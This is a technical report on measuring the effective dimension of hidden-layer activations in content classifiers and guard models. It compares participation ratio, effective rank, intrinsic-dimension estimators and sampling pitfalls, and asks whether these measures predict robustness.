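# Effective dimension of hidden layers in content classifiers, and whether it predicts robustness

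## How a content classifier represents text, and the ways its inputs can change

A content classifier is a model that assigns text to policy categories such as toxic, harmful or allowed. Social platforms use content classifiers to moderate posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. A classifier made by adapting a language model to this task is usually called a guard model. Guard models and other content classifiers are neural networks, which convert text into lists of numbers and transform those lists through a stack of hidden layers to produce a category.

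Each list may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many of them rise and fall together from one text to the next, so a layer may vary along far fewer independent directions than its width suggests. *Effective dimension* is a soft count of those directions. Robustness is how well a classifier's classifications stay correct when its input differs from the text its developers trained and tested it on. Researchers have looked for a link between effective dimension and robustness mostly in image classifiers. Studying that link for text first requires specifying what varies inside the classifier and how its input can change.

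### From a sentence to a verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes content moderation as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy and then applying a threshold to that probability. Text classifiers all work in much the same way, so a sentiment classifier can serve as an example. Hugging Face's course page *Behind the pipeline* follows the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" through a small model that labels text as positive or negative.

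A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens (words, word fragments or punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence becomes 16 integers, including two for special markers that the tokenizer adds at the start and end. The model's first layer replaces each integer with a vector of 768 numbers. Later layers update these vectors using attention, an operation that mixes information between positions, so the vector for "course" comes to depend on the words around it. The last layer still outputs 16 vectors of 768 numbers each.

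To classify the whole sentence, the model needs a single vector. BERT, the ancestor of this classifier (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), puts a special classification token at the front of every input and uses that token's final vector to represent the whole text. Other designs average the vectors of all tokens. Classifiers derived from left-to-right language models often use the last token's vector, because each position in these models receives information only from the positions before it, so only the last can draw on the entire text. Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. An input's *activation* at a hidden layer is the vector the layer produces for that input, after pooling if there are several tokens.

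Next, the head computes a number called a logit for each label. In the simplest head, the single linear layer that Devlin and colleagues add to BERT, each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. In the Hugging Face example, the logits are −1.56 for negative and 1.61 for positive, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities of 0.04 and 0.96. With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, here 3.17, so a linear head measures how far the activation lies along one direction in the 768-dimensional space. Moving the activation at right angles to that direction does not change the score.

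Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) says that operators usually choose the threshold by fixing a small false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. They then measure the share of harmful texts it still catches. An input's *margin* is the distance between its score and the threshold. When the margin is small, a small shift along the head's direction is enough to reverse the classifier's decision.

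### Encoders, guards and probes

Content classifiers come in three common forms, and the activation worth measuring sits in a different place in each.

The oldest of these designs still in wide use is the fine-tuned encoder with a linear head. The base version of BERT, for example, has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 110 million parameters. Its developers pretrained it to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. To turn it into a classifier, developers add the head and train all the parameters further on labeled examples. LeanGuard, which Na built on a more recent encoder with 395 million parameters, attaches three linear heads to a single vector. They predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot complied or refused.

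Fine-tuning changes the layer as well as the head, so it can affect measurements of the layer. Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), even after fine-tuning the vector leaves out useful information that other tokens and earlier layers hold. Effective dimension therefore describes one layer and one way of pooling, not the classifier as a whole.

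A guard model can instead generate its verdict as text. Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned from a general language model at Meta, takes a prompt that contains a numbered list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case a list of the categories violated. The probability of the first generated token supplies the score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) spells out the arithmetic: take the logits $z$ of the two candidate words, compute

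$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}},$$

and compare the result with an adjustable threshold. This is the same softmax as in the encoder. A language model's output layer is itself a linear map from the last activation to one logit per vocabulary entry, so a guard of this kind has a linear head too, made of the two rows that belong to "safe" and "unsafe".

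The equivalence depends on the format. If every output opens with the same heading, the first token doesn't indicate the verdict, and the relevant activation comes a few tokens later. That activation is even harder to identify when a guard writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the verdict. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) released both a variant that writes a verdict and one with a classification head that works token by token, so that it can interrupt a harmful answer before it is complete.

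In the third form, the *linear probe*, a developer leaves an existing model unchanged, often the chatbot being monitored, and trains only a small linear classifier on its activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compute the score as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For $h$, they try the average activation over all tokens, and also the last token's activation after they add a suffix asking the model whether the input is harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the chatbot has to compute these activations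 anyway.

A layer's effective dimension cannot predict differences in robustness between two probes that use that layer with the same pooling. The probes share every activation and therefore the same effective dimension, but their weights may differ, and one may be much more robust than the other.

### Variance, principal directions and the spectrum

If a layer had only two coordinates, we could plot its activation for each of a thousand ordinary comments as a dot. The variance of the first coordinate, its average squared distance from its mean, measures how widely the dots spread from left to right, and the variance of the second measures their spread up and down. The covariance measures whether the two coordinates move together. If it is zero and the variances are equal, the cloud of dots is roughly equally wide in every direction. If it is positive and large relative to the variances,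 the dots form a narrow ellipse running diagonally from bottom left to top right.

The *principal directions* are the axes of that ellipse. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The variance is then 9 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. The total is still 10, because rotating the axes only redistributes the variance. The two coordinates have equal variance, but 90% of the total lies along a single direction.

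The same construction works at any width. For $n$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with mean $\bar h$, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top.$$

A layer of width 768 has a covariance matrix with 768 variances on its diagonal and 294,528 distinct covariances off it. The matrix's eigenvectors are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the *spectrum*. The ellipse in the two-dimensional example has the spectrum (9, 1), while a round cloud with the same total variance has the spectrum (5, 5). The participation ratio, a common way to summarize a spectrum as an effective number of dimensions, is about 1.2 for the ellipse and 2 for the round cloud.

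Concentrated spectra are common in data with many related variables. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a work on genetic data, notes that it is not unusual for two principal directions to capture over 95% of the variance. This isn't evidence about text models, but there are reasons to expect some concentration in them too. All 768 coordinates of a layer are functions of the same previous layer. A property such as length, topic or formality can shift hundreds of them at once, and if it shifts them in fixed proportion, it adds only one direction of variation. The texts may also be narrow. For example, comments on a recipe site differ in fewer ways than the books and encyclopedia articles on which BERT was pretrained. Finally, a two-label training objective rewards the classifier only for separating texts along the head's direction. In the extreme case, called *neural collapse*,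 the activations of each class shrink towards a single point late in training.

The recipe site also shows that a spectrum depends on both the layer and the collection of texts. Running the unchanged classifier on a broader collection may well raise the count.

### What can change in the input

*Rewording* changes the form of a text but keeps its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two chatbot replies, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Both decline a request, so a guard should classify both as safe. When a rewording moves the score across the threshold, Pinneri and Louizos call the result a label flip. The second reply also describes the conversation as "unsafe", which the first does not, so someone has to decide which rewordings are close enough to count as having the same meaning.

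Rewording is one kind of *same-label shift*, a change in the inputs that leaves the set of labels and their meaning unchanged. A classifier trained on newspaper comments may move to a gaming platform, where "we got destroyed by the last boss" is ordinary chat. The topic may change from politics to baking, where "beat" and "whip" are cooking terms. The dialect may change too, as in Glasgow, where "pure dead brilliant" is high praise. New slang appears over time, such as "this song slaps". Length can also change, and Kramár and colleagues test probes on very long prompts and on conversations of several turns. In most of these shifts, unlike rewording, the new texts are not paired with the old ones, so a tester cannot count how often the classifier's decision flips within a pair. The tester has to label the new collection and compare error rates between the two.

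A change counts as a shift here only if the policy stays fixed. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. Switching modes changes which verdicts are correct but not the inputs, so it is a change of labels rather than a shift.

In a *new-class shift*, the categories are new. For example, the moderators of a film forum might want to use their toxicity classifier to hide spoilers, which its training labels never distinguished from other polite remarks. Real policies also differ in their categories. Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, while Perspective API, Google's older service for scoring comments, has none. An operator can try adding a new category to Llama Guard's prompt without further training. Researchers who study representations usually freeze the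 layer and fit a new linear probe on examples of the new class. This tests whether the activations still contain the distinction, not whether the classifier's original verdicts still hold.

A *deliberate attack* can look like any of these changes, but somebody picks it because it alters the verdict. A player who wants to call a friend a muppet in a chat that blocks the word might try "mupp3t", then "m u p p e t", and keep whichever gets through. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be good enough for ordinary rewordings, which reflect how people happen to write, but too high against an attacker who can keep trying.

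### The practical question

A developer about to put a classifier into service has ordinary inputs and can easily compute their activations. Shifted inputs are harder to get. Next year's slang does not exist yet, the new platform has not opened, and someone has to check that rewordings preserve the original meaning. The spectrum can be computed without shifted text and, in its basic form, without labels. A number computed from ordinary inputs would be useful only if it could warn of failures before shifted data are available and add to what the developer already knows from the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text.

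A higher count could plausibly help, because a layer that varies along many directions may have kept distinctions that its training labels did not require. If the toxicity classifier on the film forum still represents both what a comment is about and how rude it is, a new probe can use the information about content to find spoilers. If the layer represents little more than rudeness, no choice of weights in the head will recover that information.

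Extra directions could about as plausibly make a classifier less robust. Some may carry wording, length or the habits of one platform. If the head gives these even small weights, because they happened to correlate with the labels in the training data, a harmless rewording can change the score. Which effect is larger depends on what the directions carry and how the head weights them. The eigenvalues alone do not show either, because a layer with forty directions of meaning and a layer with forty directions of style can have identical spectra.

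## Choosing a measure of effective dimension

Measuring a layer's effective dimension requires a rule for counting directions with unequal variance. The ellipse with variances 9 and 1 varies along two directions, but it is closer to a line than a round cloud with variances 5 and 5 is. Researchers have proposed several measures, and for some spectra their values differ by a factor of more than fifty.

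Terminology also varies between papers. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, and *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) uses "effective dimensionality" for it. Elsewhere in machine learning, "effective rank" usually means a different quantity that tends to be higher, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without its formula.

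To compare the formulas, suppose a layer's covariance matrix has the six eigenvalues 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 20, so the first principal direction holds 50% of the variance, the second 25%, the third 10%, and the other three 5% each. Below, $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is its share of the total.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

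$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For the example, this gives 400/132, or about 3.03. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly $D$. Any unevenness lowers it. With $r$ nonzero eigenvalues whose mean is $\mu$ and whose variance is $s^2$, the same formula becomes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{r}{1 + s^2/\mu^2},$$

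which *Differential Functionalism* describes as the rank with a penalty for unevenness. Here $r$ is 6, $\mu$ is 3.33 and $s^2$ is 10.89, so the penalty divides 6 by 1.98.

The idea comes from physics, where the reciprocal of PR distinguishes a quantum state spread over a whole material from one confined to a few sites. Neuroscientists adopted it to describe recordings of many neurons. Its main attraction is stability. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) gives the example of a model with ten dimensions, two of which hold 95% of the variance. If the variance is split evenly between the two large dimensions and evenly among the eight small ones, PR is 2.2.

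Chun and colleagues take from earlier work in neuroscience the rule of thumb that if PR is about n, the top n directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance. In the worked spectrum, the top three hold 85%. The rule fails when one direction dominates. For example, with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, PR is 3.96, but the top four directions hold only about half of the variance. The rest is spread across the other 97 directions.

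Content classifiers could easily produce such a spectrum. Training pushes harmful and allowed texts apart along the head's direction, so the gap between the two classes may account for most of the variance when a tester pools them. In that case, PR mainly reflects the size of the gap. Computing PR separately within each class removes this effect.

### Entropy-based effective rank

In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a count that takes the shares $p_i$ as if they were probabilities, computes their Shannon entropy, and exponentiates it:

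$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The worked spectrum has an entropy of 1.373, so its effective rank is about 3.95. Like PR, effective rank runs from 1, when a single direction holds all the variance, to the number of nonzero eigenvalues, when they are all equal. Between those extremes the two measures differ, because small shares of the variance contribute more to the entropy than to PR, where squaring makes them almost vanish.

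Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, shows that both belong to one family, which ecologists use to count the "effective number of species" in a habitat:

$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The parameter $q$ sets how strongly the large eigenvalues dominate, and the effective dimension never rises as $q$ increases. At $q=0$, every nonzero eigenvalue counts equally, and the worked spectrum has 6 dimensions. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the effective rank, which is 3.95. At $q=2$ it is PR, which is 3.03. As $q$ goes to infinity, it approaches the ratio of the total variance to the largest eigenvalue, and that ratio is 2 here.

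The measures can differ greatly on real data. Del Giudice computed them for 30 personality traits in a sample of 617,180 people. The effective rank was 17.47, PR was 10.78, and the version based only on the largest eigenvalue was 4.44. Because the differences can be this large, an effective rank from one classifier is not comparable with a PR from another. Del Giudice recommends the effective rank for general use and PR for a conservative figure.

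The effective rank has two versions, one computed from the covariance matrix and one from the matrix of activations. Roy and Vetterli define it for any matrix, using that matrix's singular values. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. The activation matrix has one row per text, and once the mean is removed, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the worked spectrum gives 5.36 instead of 3.95. RankMe, a score for image models that needs no labels, uses the second version, according to the formula in *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026).

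### Variance thresholds and rank

Many analysts prefer a count they can explain in one sentence: the smallest number of principal directions that together hold a chosen share of the variance. For a share $\tau$ and eigenvalues in descending order,

$$k_\tau = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge \tau\right\}.$$

The first four directions of the worked spectrum hold exactly 90% of the variance, so $k_{0.9}$ is 4. If the largest eigenvalue fell from 10 to 9.9, they would hold 89.95% and $k_{0.9}$ would rise to 5. An 80% threshold gives 3 and a 95% threshold gives 5. Del Giudice calls such cutoffs arbitrary, which is fair when the purpose is to describe a layer, but in compression the cutoff limits how much of the activations' variance can be lost.

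Text representations can require many directions to reach a variance threshold. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 chatbots write metaphors about twelve topics, such as time and food, and converted the answers into vectors with two text-embedding models. Reaching 90% of the variance within a topic took 60–110 directions, although every answer responded to the same short request. The embedding models are general-purpose, so the figure does not carry over to a fine-tuned content classifier.

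The *rank* is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 6 in the example. Rounding errors turn exact zeros into very small numbers, so software reports a *numerical rank*, the number of eigenvalues (or singular values) above a small tolerance. For real activations, the numerical rank is often the maximum possible, which is the smaller of the layer's width and one less than the number of texts. It can reveal that some directions in a layer are completely unused, but it is a poor measure of how evenly the variance is spread across the others.

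### A long tail of small eigenvalues

The example spectrum is too short to resemble that of a real layer, which has hundreds of eigenvalues, most of them small. Suppose we add 200 eigenvalues of 0.01 each. Together they contribute 2 units of variance, one eleventh of the new total of 22.

| Measure | Six eigenvalues | With the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.03 | 3.67 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.95 | 7.65 |
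| Effective rank, from singular values of the activations | 5.36 | about 115 |
| Directions for 90% of the variance | 4 | 6 |
| Directions for 95% of the variance | 5 | 96 |
| Rank | 6 | 206 |

PR rises only because the total variance has grown, since the squares of the tail eigenvalues add just 0.02 to the denominator. The effective rank nearly doubles, but it rises more than twentyfold if computed from the singular values of the activations. Each tail eigenvalue of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, so the tail then makes up two thirds of the sum. The threshold counts differ because the six original directions hold 90.9% of the variance, so they meet the 90% cutoff, but reaching 95% takes ninety more directions. The numerical rank is still 6 at a tolerance of 0.05 but 206 at 0.005.

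The best answer depends on what the tail contains. If it contains rounding error and stray punctuation, it should get little weight, as it does in PR. But the tail may also contain rare distinctions. If one comment in a thousand contains a threat, and threats shift the activation by a fixed distance along a separate direction, the variance along that direction is about 0.001 times the squared distance. A property found in half of all comments that shifts the activation equally far has a variance of 0.25 times the squared distance. The PR of the two directions together is 1.01, so threats add only about 0.01 to the effective dimension, even though a moderator may care about them most.

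### Size, units and width

None of these counts depends on the size of the cloud of activations. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the shares unchanged, and therefore PR and effective rank too. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor data, answers about time were among the most tightly packed of the twelve topics, because most of them compared time to a river. Yet time was one of the two most diverse topics by PR and effective rank, because the little variation that remained pointed in many directions. Similarly, in a classifier approaching neural collapse, a class's within-class PR stays the same if its activations shrink evenly towards their mean. A tester who wants to know how tightly a class clusters should also report the total variance.

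PR also depends on whether we compute it from covariances or correlations. Some analysts first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. For a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates whose variances are 9 and 1, PR is 1.22 from the covariance matrix and 2 from the correlation matrix. Rotating the same cloud by 45 degrees produces the diagonal ellipse from the previous section, and both matrices then give 1.22. PR from the covariance matrix doesn't change when we rotate the axes, so it is the safer default for hidden layers, where the choice of axes has no obvious meaning.

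Stretching individual directions, however, can change a layer's PR. For example, a developer could double the activations along the layer's weakest direction and halve the linear head's weight on it. The PR would change, but the classifier would return exactly the same score for every text. Two equally robust classifiers can therefore have different PRs only because their layers scale directions differently.

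Width also limits comparisons. An effective dimension computed from a covariance matrix cannot exceed the layer's width, so a layer of width 4,096 can reach a PR of 1,000 but a layer of width 768 cannot. Mordacq and colleagues found that the largest image model they compared had an unusually high RankMe score compared with a smaller model of similar accuracy, and they cite this limit as a reason. Dividing PR by width puts layers of different widths on a scale from 0 to 1, but it then measures the fraction of the available space that the activations occupy rather than the number of dimensions.

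Finally, all these measures give distorted values when the sample contains too few texts, and PR usually comes out too low.

### Curved sets and intrinsic dimension

A covariance matrix describes spread along straight lines, so it can greatly overstate the dimension of a curved set. A point moving around a circle needs only one number, its angle, to fix its position. Yet its two coordinates have equal variance and zero covariance, so PR is 2. The gap can be as large as we like. Give a layer $2m$ coordinates and let a single number $t$, running from 0 to $2\pi$, determine them all:

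$$h(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos mt, \sin mt).$$

Averaged over $t$, every coordinate has variance ½ and every pair has covariance zero, so the $2m$ eigenvalues are equal and PR is $2m$. With $m = 50$, a one-dimensional curve has a PR of 100.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, which is 1 here. Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than PR. A six-dimensional Gaussian cloud with the variances of the worked spectrum has an intrinsic dimension of 6 and a PR of 3.03, because intrinsic dimension does not depend on how far the set extends in each direction. For this reason, Del Giudice warns against using PR or effective rank as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension.

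The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions during training. Mordacq and colleagues found that an image model's RankMe score rose as it trained, while its intrinsic dimension fell. They suggest that training squeezes images onto a simpler surface while spreading that surface across more directions. If a similar pattern holds for text classifiers, "higher dimension helps" could be true for PR and false for intrinsic dimension in the same models.

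### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbors

Nobody can see the surface on which real activations lie, so estimators infer its dimension from distances between nearby points. The most common one, TwoNN, uses only two distances per point. Facco and colleagues, who introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from the fact that the volume within distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$ on a $d$-dimensional surface. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If points fall independently and with roughly constant density around each location, the probability that this ratio exceeds a given value is

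$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

For half of all points on a line, the second-nearest neighbor is more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, this is true for about one point in a thousand. Ratios of the second distance to the first that are close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

To estimate $d$, a tester computes the ratio $\mu$ for every activation, sorts the ratios, and plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln \mu$ for each one, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios no larger than $\mu$. The points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* adds that the method's inventors advise leaving out the largest ratios before fitting.

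The maximum likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses more neighbors. If $T_j$ is the distance from a point to its $j$-th nearest neighbor, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

and the tester averages over all points. A larger $k$ gives a steadier estimate, but it covers a wider region, where the surface may bend or the density may change.

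Both estimators can fail on very simple data. Mordacq and colleagues placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Neither estimator recovered this value, and TwoNN's estimate grew without limit. Even spacing puts a point's two nearest neighbors at almost the same distance, so the ratios of those distances are close to 1, as they would be in a very high-dimensional space. The estimator that Mordacq and colleagues favor gave the correct dimension. It connects all points by the shortest possible network of lines and measures how the network's total length grows with sample size.

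Near-duplicates in a collection of text can make TwoNN's estimate too low, because the method assumes that points are independent. Suppose a tester pools 1,000 comments with one rewording of each, and the activations within a pair are ten times closer together than those of unrelated comments. The ratio of each point's second-nearest-neighbor distance to its nearest-neighbor distance is then about 10. TwoNN, computed as one over the average logarithm of these ratios, returns about 0.4, whatever the shape of the data. Reposts and form letters have a similar effect. Testers should remove near-duplicates before estimating intrinsic dimension.

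Noise raises the estimated dimension. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) generated data from a few hidden variables, mapped them into 500 coordinates and added random noise. As the noise grew, TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator became much less accurate, and their estimates rose towards 500. A frozen classifier produces the same activation every time it processes a given text, so it adds no measurement noise, but typing errors and stray punctuation in the text may raise the estimate in much the same way.

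Facco and colleagues check the estimate by repeating it on smaller and smaller random subsamples, in which neighbors lie farther apart, and looking for a range of subsample sizes over which it stays constant. A second check is whether the plot is in fact a straight line. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* reports a curved plot for one family of proteins and traces the curve to a distance measure that could not exceed 1. Cosine distance between activations also has an upper limit, so anyone who uses it should inspect the plot before trusting the slope.

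Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, compared several estimators on three language models. The estimates correlated with one another, though TwoNN deviated most, and for well-formed texts they mostly fell between 5 and 15. They also infer a linear dimension of about 60, which they take as a sign of strong curvature. This inference is indirect, because 60 is the number of principal directions at which the share of variance explained correlated best with intrinsic dimension. They measured the cloud formed by the tokens of a single text, whereas this report treats a classifier's layer as having one activation per text. Neither number can therefore be used to predict the dimension of a guard model's activations over a thousand different prompts.

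### Directions and features

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often use *feature* to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a threat" or "quotes a song lyric". A PR of 20 does not mean that a layer represents twenty independent features, even if every feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space.

If two features usually appear in the same comments, as insults and swear words might, the cloud can be as narrow as the ellipse from the previous section and have a PR of only 1.2, even though each feature has its own direction. Features can also differ in variance, as the rare threats did. Principal directions are always perpendicular, but feature directions need not be, so a principal direction may mix several features and match none of them.

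A layer can also hold more features than it has coordinates, which is called *superposition*. For example, a layer with two coordinates can represent five features as arrows from the center of a regular pentagon to its corners. If every text contains exactly one feature, the cloud consists of five dots. Its variance is the same in all directions, so PR and rank are both 2, yet anyone who knows the arrows can tell which of the five features is present. When two features occur together, this can fail. The arrows to two nonadjacent corners add up to a shorter copy of the arrow between them, so the layer seems to represent a feature that the text lacks. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) confirms this in small artificial networks, where the number of features per dimension increased as each feature became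 less frequent.

To count features in real networks, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the data and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use this dictionary to compute an effective number of features. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many inputs, divide by the total to get shares, and exponentiate the entropy of those shares. The formula is the same as for effective rank, but because it applies to dictionary entries rather than principal directions, the result can exceed the layer's width, which is the upper limit for PR. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512, about 21,000 entries were active and the effective number was 5,600.

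The larger number is not necessarily more accurate. Bereska and colleagues tested their method on 100 artificial networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, and its results correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. But when they varied the dictionary's size on another artificial task, the count leveled off only if training penalized active entries strongly enough. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. They conclude that absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and that only comparisons under identical settings are meaningful. The entropy also gives rare features little weight, so this method would undercount the threats as well.

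### Three things called "dimension"

Papers on language models use "dimension" to mean at least three things. One is the *width* of the embedding, such as BERT's 768 coordinates per token. Developers choose the width before training, and it does not depend on the texts.

Another is the dimension of *parameter space*, in which each of BERT's roughly 110 million weights is a coordinate. Here, "intrinsic dimension" means the number of directions in which training must be able to move the weights to reach a good solution. Pedashenko and colleagues recount that work from 2018 onward found that this number can be small, which inspired LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning large models with fewer computing resources. A guard model fine-tuned with a low-rank update can still have activations with a high PR, because the update is added to weights that already represent many distinctions.

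This report is about the remaining one, the dimension of *activations*. Even PR has to be labeled as describing activations or weights, because *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it for both hidden activations and weight matrices. A weight matrix may be able to pass on variation in hundreds of directions even if the activations it receives vary along only a few.

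### Matching the measure to the question

PR and effective rank, computed from the same covariance matrix, are a useful pair for comparing classifiers. Computing both takes little extra computation, and a wide gap between them indicates a long tail of small eigenvalues. A nearest-neighbor estimate is worth adding if the tester suspects curvature and has enough distinct texts.

| Question | Suitable measure | What can mislead |
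|---|---|---|
| How evenly do a layer's main directions share its variance? | Participation ratio | One dominant direction, such as the gap between classes |
| Does the layer also vary along many weak directions? | Effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues | Confusing it with the version based on singular values of the activations |
| How many directions must a compressed copy keep? | Threshold count, at several cutoffs | Jumps near the cutoff; long tails |
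| Are some directions completely unused? | Numerical rank | The tolerance; fewer texts than coordinates |
| How many coordinates describe the activations locally, even on a curved surface? | TwoNN or maximum likelihood | Duplicates, paired rewordings and noise |
| How tightly do the activations of a class cluster? | Total within-class variance | Differences in scale between layers |
| How many features does the layer represent? | Effective number of sparse-autoencoder features | Dictionary size and training penalty; rare features |

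## Collecting activations and correcting the estimate

To estimate a layer's PR, a tester chooses texts, removes duplicates, runs the rest through the classifier and saves one activation per text. The tester then subtracts the mean activation, computes the spectrum, corrects the PR for the limited number of texts and reports it with an interval. Several of these steps can change the result by a factor of two or more.

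### Choosing the texts

The spectrum depends on the texts, so they should resemble the ones the classifier will handle in use. For a forum, a random sample of last month's comments would do. Texts from the training set are a poor choice, because training may have pulled their activations closer together within each class than the activations of new texts.

A tester comparing several classifiers should give them all the same texts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) follows this rule when it compares the PR of survey answers from people and from two chatbots. It uses only the 12,442 respondents with valid answers to every question in all three sources, so gaps in the data cannot produce a difference in PR.

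The format around each text also affects the estimate. Guard models usually receive text inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared three chat models with the base models they were trained from. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's on 200 harmful requests and counted the directions needed to hold 95% of the variance in the differences. When only the chat model received the template, the count was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high as when both models did. He measured differences between models rather than activations themselves, but a tester who compares a guard with the model it was trained from could make the same mistake.

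Copies distort the estimate even in a very large collection. Suppose a layer varies equally along 100 directions, so its PR is 100, and then copies of a form letter are added until they make up 10% of the texts. The copies all have the same activation, so they add variance only along the direction that separates them from the other texts. If the letter's activation is about as far from the mean as an ordinary text's, PR falls to 55. The tester can find near-copies by stripping names, numbers and punctuation before comparing texts. A reworded comment is also a near-copy, so only the original should be included in the estimate.

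### Layer, token and length

The natural layer to measure is the one that the head takes as input, at the token or average that the head uses. Earlier layers can be informative, but their values do not follow a fixed pattern. In a Llama 3 language model, Chun and colleagues found that PR rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found a dip in the middle layers of all eight models they examined. The two studies used different texts and models, and Chun and colleagues took only the last token of each sentence, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues pooled many tokens. A tester should therefore choose the layers in advance instead of searching for one that gives the expected answer.

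Text length can affect PR when the pooling rule averages over tokens. If the tokens of a text varied independently, the average of 10 tokens would have a tenth of the variance of a single token, and the average of 1,000 would have a thousandth. Short comments would then tend to lie much farther from the mean than long ones, and would largely determine the spectrum. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes a related effect, in which averaging word vectors lowers the standard deviation and makes even slight outlier coordinates stand out.

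Text length affects the estimate even when only the last token is used. Chakraborty and colleagues measured PR after 20 to 150 tokens of text and found that it changed with length differently across models. They summarize each model by its highest value. For classifiers, comparing texts in the same length range, such as 20–50 tokens, is simpler. Otherwise, a platform may seem to have a different dimension only because its posts are longer.

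### Centering and very large coordinates

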